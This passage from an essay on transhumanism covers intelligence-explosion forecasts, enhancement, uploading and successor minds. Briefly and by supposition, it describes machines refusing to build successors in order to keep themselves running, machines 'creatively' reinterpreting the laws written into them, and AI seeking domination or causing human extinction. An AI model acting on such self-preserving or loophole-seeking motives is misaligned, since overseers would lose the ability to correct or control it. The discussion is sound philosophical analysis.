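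Forecasts of full automation don't settle the question either. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a system wouldn't guarantee an acceleration, since each successor might be harder to improve than the last. When METR asked forecasters in August 2025 about a threefold speed-up in the growth of effective compute by 2029, experts gave it a 20% chance and a group with strong forecasting records gave it 8%. Those forecasts are more than a year old and predate much of the evidence above.

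### Would anyone want to continue?

Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people choose to prevent it. They might refuse to build machines more intelligent than themselves, or governments might ban the research. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they generally agreed that the United States wouldn't try to prevent the building of such machines, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

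The machines might also choose not to build more capable successors. Their designers could leave out any desire to do so, or the machines could conclude that a successor would be against their interests. A machine that designs a more capable mind faces the same problem its human makers did, because it can't be sure that the new mind will share its goals or keep the old one running. It might prefer to improve itself in small steps that it can check and undo, which would be slower.

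Chalmers considers the reply that one machine with a strong desire for better successors would be enough. He accepts this if that machine is the first to surpass people. If others came before it, they might be able to stop it.

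## Do the limits of the brain give us a reason to build or become machines?

Even if the forecast in step 4 is right and machines keep improving, people need a reason to build them or become them. A limit gives someone a reason to act only if overcoming it would do some good. For example, people can't hear most of the calls that bats make, but hardly anyone would have an operation to change that.

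It also matters who would benefit. Suppose a woman wishes she had the time and the memory to learn Greek. Transhumanists have made three proposals, which differ in who ends up knowing it:

- *Extension* would improve her memory or lengthen her life, so she could learn it herself.
- *Uploading* would copy her mind into a computer. The copy might learn Greek quickly, but philosophers disagree about whether it would be her.
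- *Successors* would be new minds that engineers had designed or trained. They could read all of Greek literature in a day, and she still wouldn't know the alphabet.

Writers often don't distinguish between building machines and becoming them. In *Posthumans in Nature*, a letter to an editor, Bostrom (1999) predicted that the human organism would sooner or later either change dramatically or become obsolete because of artificial life. Those are very different fates for the human concerned. Minsky expected people to replace every part of their brains, and he also called future machines our "mind-children", a phrase he took from Moravec. He saw little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them". But having children doesn't keep anyone alive, so a reason to build machines may not be a reason to become one, or vice versa.

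### The case for extending people

Max More, a philosopher who helped to found modern transhumanism, made a well-known case for extension at a conference in Berkeley in 1999. In the version he later posted on his blog, *A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 2009), he thanks nature for giving people language, reason and curiosity. But he complains that people age and die just as they begin to grow wise, that they have limited memories and poor control over their impulses, and that they never got an operating manual.

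In his letter, More announces seven amendments to the "human constitution". People will end ageing, sharpen their senses, expand their working memory, add a "metabrain" of sensors and processors to the brain, take charge of their genes and reshape their emotions. In the seventh amendment, they refuse to remain purely biological. All seven improve people who already exist, so the letter gives little support to anyone who wants to build successors to humanity. In *Post-humanism*, an email discussion about what to call the movement's goal, More also stressed that he wanted to refine and augment humanity, not do away with it.

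The letter lists complaints but doesn't show that a life without these limits would be better. Bostrom (2008) tries to show this in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He counts someone as posthuman if their health, thinking or emotional life goes far beyond what anyone could now achieve without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. He sets aside the cost, the danger and the effects on society, so even if he is right, trying to become posthuman might be unwise.

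Much of his evidence comes from people who already have more of these things than most. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% wouldn't give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. Bostrom also thinks gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with little talent. He infers that extra life and ability are unlikely to stop being valuable exactly where the human range ends. The evidence is suggestive at best. As he acknowledges, gifted musicians may be gifted partly because they were always unusually keen. Somebody who wants another year of life at 90 also may not want another 500 years.

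He adds a story about a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and sea stretching to the horizon, and says that so much land must contain something valuable. The range of possible posthuman lives is similarly vast, though Bostrom accepts that it must include terrible lives too. In *What is transhumanism*, he says that the chance of finding something precious outside the human range is a reason to go and look. That is a good argument for changes people can undo, as a tribesman could by walking home, but someone who has replaced her brain probably can't get the old one back.

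### Would a better memory be better?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with worse service. Offered a choice of six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had. Fewer than 6% chose the other group's. Bostrom and Ord suspect that this *status quo bias* also affects people's opinions about enhancement, and they propose a way to check. Applied to memory, it goes like this:

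1. Ask whether it would be good if everyone could remember somewhat more.
2. If the answer is no, ask whether it would be good if everyone remembered somewhat less.
3. If the answer is no again, human memory must already be at or near the best level, at least compared with nearby ones.
4. Since memory could have been better or worse by any amount, that would be a remarkable coincidence. Anyone who believes it should explain why, or suspect that they are biased.

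One possible explanation, among several, is that evolution found the best balance, as Hills and Hertwig's work suggests, but for conditions that have since changed. Schools would have to change their lessons only once, and the benefit would last.

A better memory might also cause unforeseen harm, but Bostrom and Ord answer that it might equally bring unforeseen benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have predicted poetry or science. This is a good answer to people who count only the risks, but it blurs the difference between extending existing minds and creating successors, because the creatures who came to enjoy poetry were not *Australopithecus* and lived millions of years later.

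Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version of the test. Suppose people can learn 50 Greek words in an evening. A chemical gets into the water supply and cuts this to 40, so doctors use a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 10. Years later the chemical disappears, and people can learn 60. Nobody would put the chemical back to return to 50. If 60 is better than 50 now, it's hard to see why the therapy would have been a mistake without the chemical.

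I find no obvious flaw in this when the changes are small, but Bostrom and Ord concede that the simple test is less conclusive for large ones. They suggest imagining that the disaster repeats and asking when people should start to refuse the therapy. If each round raised memory by 20%, memory would grow a thousandfold after 38 rounds. There may be no single round at which to stop, but the final result could still be bad, because steps that are each harmless can add up to harm.

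More memory also isn't always better. EA Forum's *Reversal test* notes that Adam Kolber, a law professor, applied the test to memory in 2006, in an article mainly about drugs that might weaken traumatic memories. A soldier might want to remember more Greek and less of the war, so control over memory may matter more than capacity.

### Losing what one values

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts modest enhancement but rejects *radical enhancement*, which would take people far beyond present human abilities. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, he argues that what a being has reason to value depends partly on what kind of being it is. Humans have reason to care about human friendships, marriages and pursuits, but a vastly more intelligent being might not. Somebody who became such a being could therefore lose what she had valued most, even if her new life was excellent by its own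 standards.

A marriage, for example, would probably not survive a large difference in thinking speed. To a mind running a million times faster than a brain, an hour's dinner with an unenhanced husband would seem to last 114 years.

Bostrom had already answered a similar objection by arguing that an enhanced person could keep her old abilities and use them when she liked, just as a listener who learns to enjoy Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. The fast wife could slow down for dinner, or her husband could speed up too. Bostrom thinks a person's identity is safest if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, and if she keeps her memories and many of her relationships. He accepts that becoming posthuman could still be bad for some people, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay as he is.

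His other answer is that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. If people normally went on to become posthuman, he says, we would pity anyone who didn't. Perhaps we would, but this shows only that people's idea of misfortune depends on what is normal, which is the bias he and Ord warned about. Children can also ask adults what growing up is like, while nobody can yet describe life with a thousandfold memory. Agar's objection is strongest against huge, sudden changes that one person makes alone, and much weaker against slow changes that a whole community makes and can stop.

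### The drive for mastery

In his 2004 essay *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he sees as a drive to master human nature. He argues that this drive makes people less able to appreciate life as a gift. He thinks good parents are open to whatever child they get. He also worries that people who had chosen their talents might feel they owed nobody anything, because they would lose the reason to share that comes from seeing their talents as luck.

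More's letter is a good example of the attitude Sandel has in mind, since in it More promises "mastery" over biological and neurological processes. Bostrom replies that his own paper is about whether posthuman lives would be good, not what wanting them reveals about a person. His point is fair but doesn't answer Sandel. The philosopher Frances Kamm gave a fuller reply in 2005, arguing that people may want mastery only for the good things it brings. For example, a patient who takes antibiotics wants to get well and need not want to dominate nature.

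Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel may pass the reversal test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they do now. If so, he can't be defending the status quo merely because it is familiar.

Sandel's objection to mastery has little force against an adult who wants a better memory for herself, but it fits the building of new minds much better. Minsky looked forward to a time when people could be "composed" to suit considered desires. Moravec saw few reasons to hesitate about keeping very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Engineers would then have more power over these machines than any parent has had over a child. If such machines can feel anything, Sandel's objection is more serious for them than for any choice between embryos.

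### Does a good life need an end?

Some philosophers think limits can be good for people. In 1973 Bernard Williams wrote about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who takes an elixir and stays 42 years old for three centuries. Everything that could interest a woman of her character has already happened to her. She is bored and cold, and refuses another dose. Williams concluded that an endless life would either become unbearably dull or change a person so much that her present wishes would give her no reason to want it. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued that people live more seriously when they know their time is short.

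Minsky's audiences had similar doubts, asking what anyone would do with five hundred years and what would happen if they outlived all their friends. His scientist friends told him they had enough questions to fill many centuries. Bostrom points out that people able to live that long could still stop when they had had enough. Makropulos had extra time but never grew mentally, and Bostrom thinks a very long life would become repetitive without such growth.

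The reversal test works well here. The US President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, suggested that a life might lose some of its worth if it lasted too long, but said that people should not shorten their lives. Bostrom and Ord reasonably ask why the present maximum should be right, if both a longer and a shorter one would be worse. A life of 500 years still ends, so we can't infer from people's need for an ending when it should come.

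Another philosopher, Walter Glannon, argued that nobody should want to live for 200 years, because memories and plans couldn't connect the beginning of such a life with its end. Bostrom answers that old people often remember their youth well, that he can easily think of projects lasting centuries, and that a better memory would solve the rest of the problem. But forgetting may be useful. In 2006 Elizabeth Parker and colleagues described a woman who could recall almost every day of her life since her early teens. The memories came even when she didn't want them, which she found exhausting. Her case supports giving people more control over what they remember, but it doesn't show that ordinary memory is the best possible.

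Minsky took more seriously the objection that the old must die so that the young can clear away worn-out ideas. He replied that the young face the same intellectual limits as the old, but a newcomer can have a fresh idea without being any cleverer. There is also some evidence for the objection. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that after leading life scientists died early, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more in their fields. Even if death does help society in this way, that doesn't show that a long life would be bad for the person living it, and compulsory retirement might have the same benefit.

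### Would an upload be the same person?

Uploading can extend a person's life only if she survives it, and a conscious copy might still be someone else. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) gives two arguments with opposite conclusions about whether the person survives.

In the first, a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave still has Dave's body, friends and bank account, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If so, it's hard to see how destroying BioDave during the scan could turn the copy into Dave.

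In the second, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems absurd that he would die in any particular month. His stream of consciousness never has to break, so after 100 months he is apparently still Dave. But the surgeons could do the same thing in hours or seconds. If he survives that, it's hard to see why he wouldn't survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

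One of these arguments must be wrong. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that one person can survive as two, even though neither is strictly identical to the original. Others say that the intermediate stages matter. If a crew replaces a ship's planks one by one, most people would call it the same ship, but they wouldn't say that of a replica built from scratch. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but unsure about sudden replacement. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31% towards thinking that the person would die.

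Agar thinks this uncertainty is enough to make uploading a bad bet. If medicine can already offer a healthy person a very long life, uploading risks all of it for a life that may be only somewhat better. The bet looks better for a dying patient, who has little left to lose.

### Who benefits from a successor?

A machine that knows Greek does not directly benefit the woman who wanted to learn it. It might help her by curing a disease or teaching her well, but then it would be useful as a tool. A successor would have to carry on after people or in place of them.

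Bostrom and Ord describe a *person-affecting* view of ethics, on which we should try to benefit those who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, we have no reason to create a being merely because it would enjoy its life. People who reject the view can say that happy successors would make the world better, but this argument supports building machines only if they can feel.

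Minsky had a different reason. He complained that traditional ethics values only individuals and neglects cultures and sciences. He thought people owed their minds to all the creatures that had struggled through evolution, and had a duty to see that this struggle didn't end in "meaningless waste". If science matters for its own sake, a machine that continues it may be worth building, but people needn't disappear for science to continue.

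Moravec regarded the machines as our descendants and hoped they would do better than us, as parents hope for their children. In his forecast, companies run by robots pay taxes that support everyone on Earth. People who leave to become machines join companies that have outlived their owners, and both keep redesigning themselves until it hardly matters which began as people and which as companies. A person could hedge by leaving behind a copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying. But any being in space that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and others will use its useful thoughts for their own goals. This future is far removed from what someone who only wants a better memory is asking for.

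### Accepting the argument and fearing the result

Hinton agrees with transhumanists that digital minds have great advantages, especially in sharing what they learn, but he finds this frightening. According to a summary of his 2023 Toronto talk, he thought such minds might be less prone than people to religion and war. He also worried about keeping their values in line with ours and stopping them from seeking to dominate. In December 2024, his personal judgement was that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of leading to human extinction within thirty years.

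Hinton has said that the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. In 2025 he suggested that developers should try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. Moravec compared people to the machines' parents, but in Hinton's comparison they are the babies and depend on the machines' affection.

Others distinguish more sharply between extending human minds and building successors to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development. Yudkowsky has also suggested making people more intelligent first, so they have a better chance of solving the problem. On this view, the brain's limits are a good reason to improve brains, but not to hurry towards building machines.

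Bostrom and Ord's reply to the argument from risk fits this position. They say that greater intelligence would help people foresee and prevent disasters. That is plausible if the more intelligent people still care about human lives. A machine with other goals could use the same intelligence to cause a disaster. Moravec hoped to prevent this by writing something like the whole of corporate law into the machines' characters and having them police one another. He expected that the laws would need adjusting for a while, because the machines would sometimes find creative ways to interpret them. If the machines are more capable than the people adjusting the laws, an early mistake could be impossible to correct.
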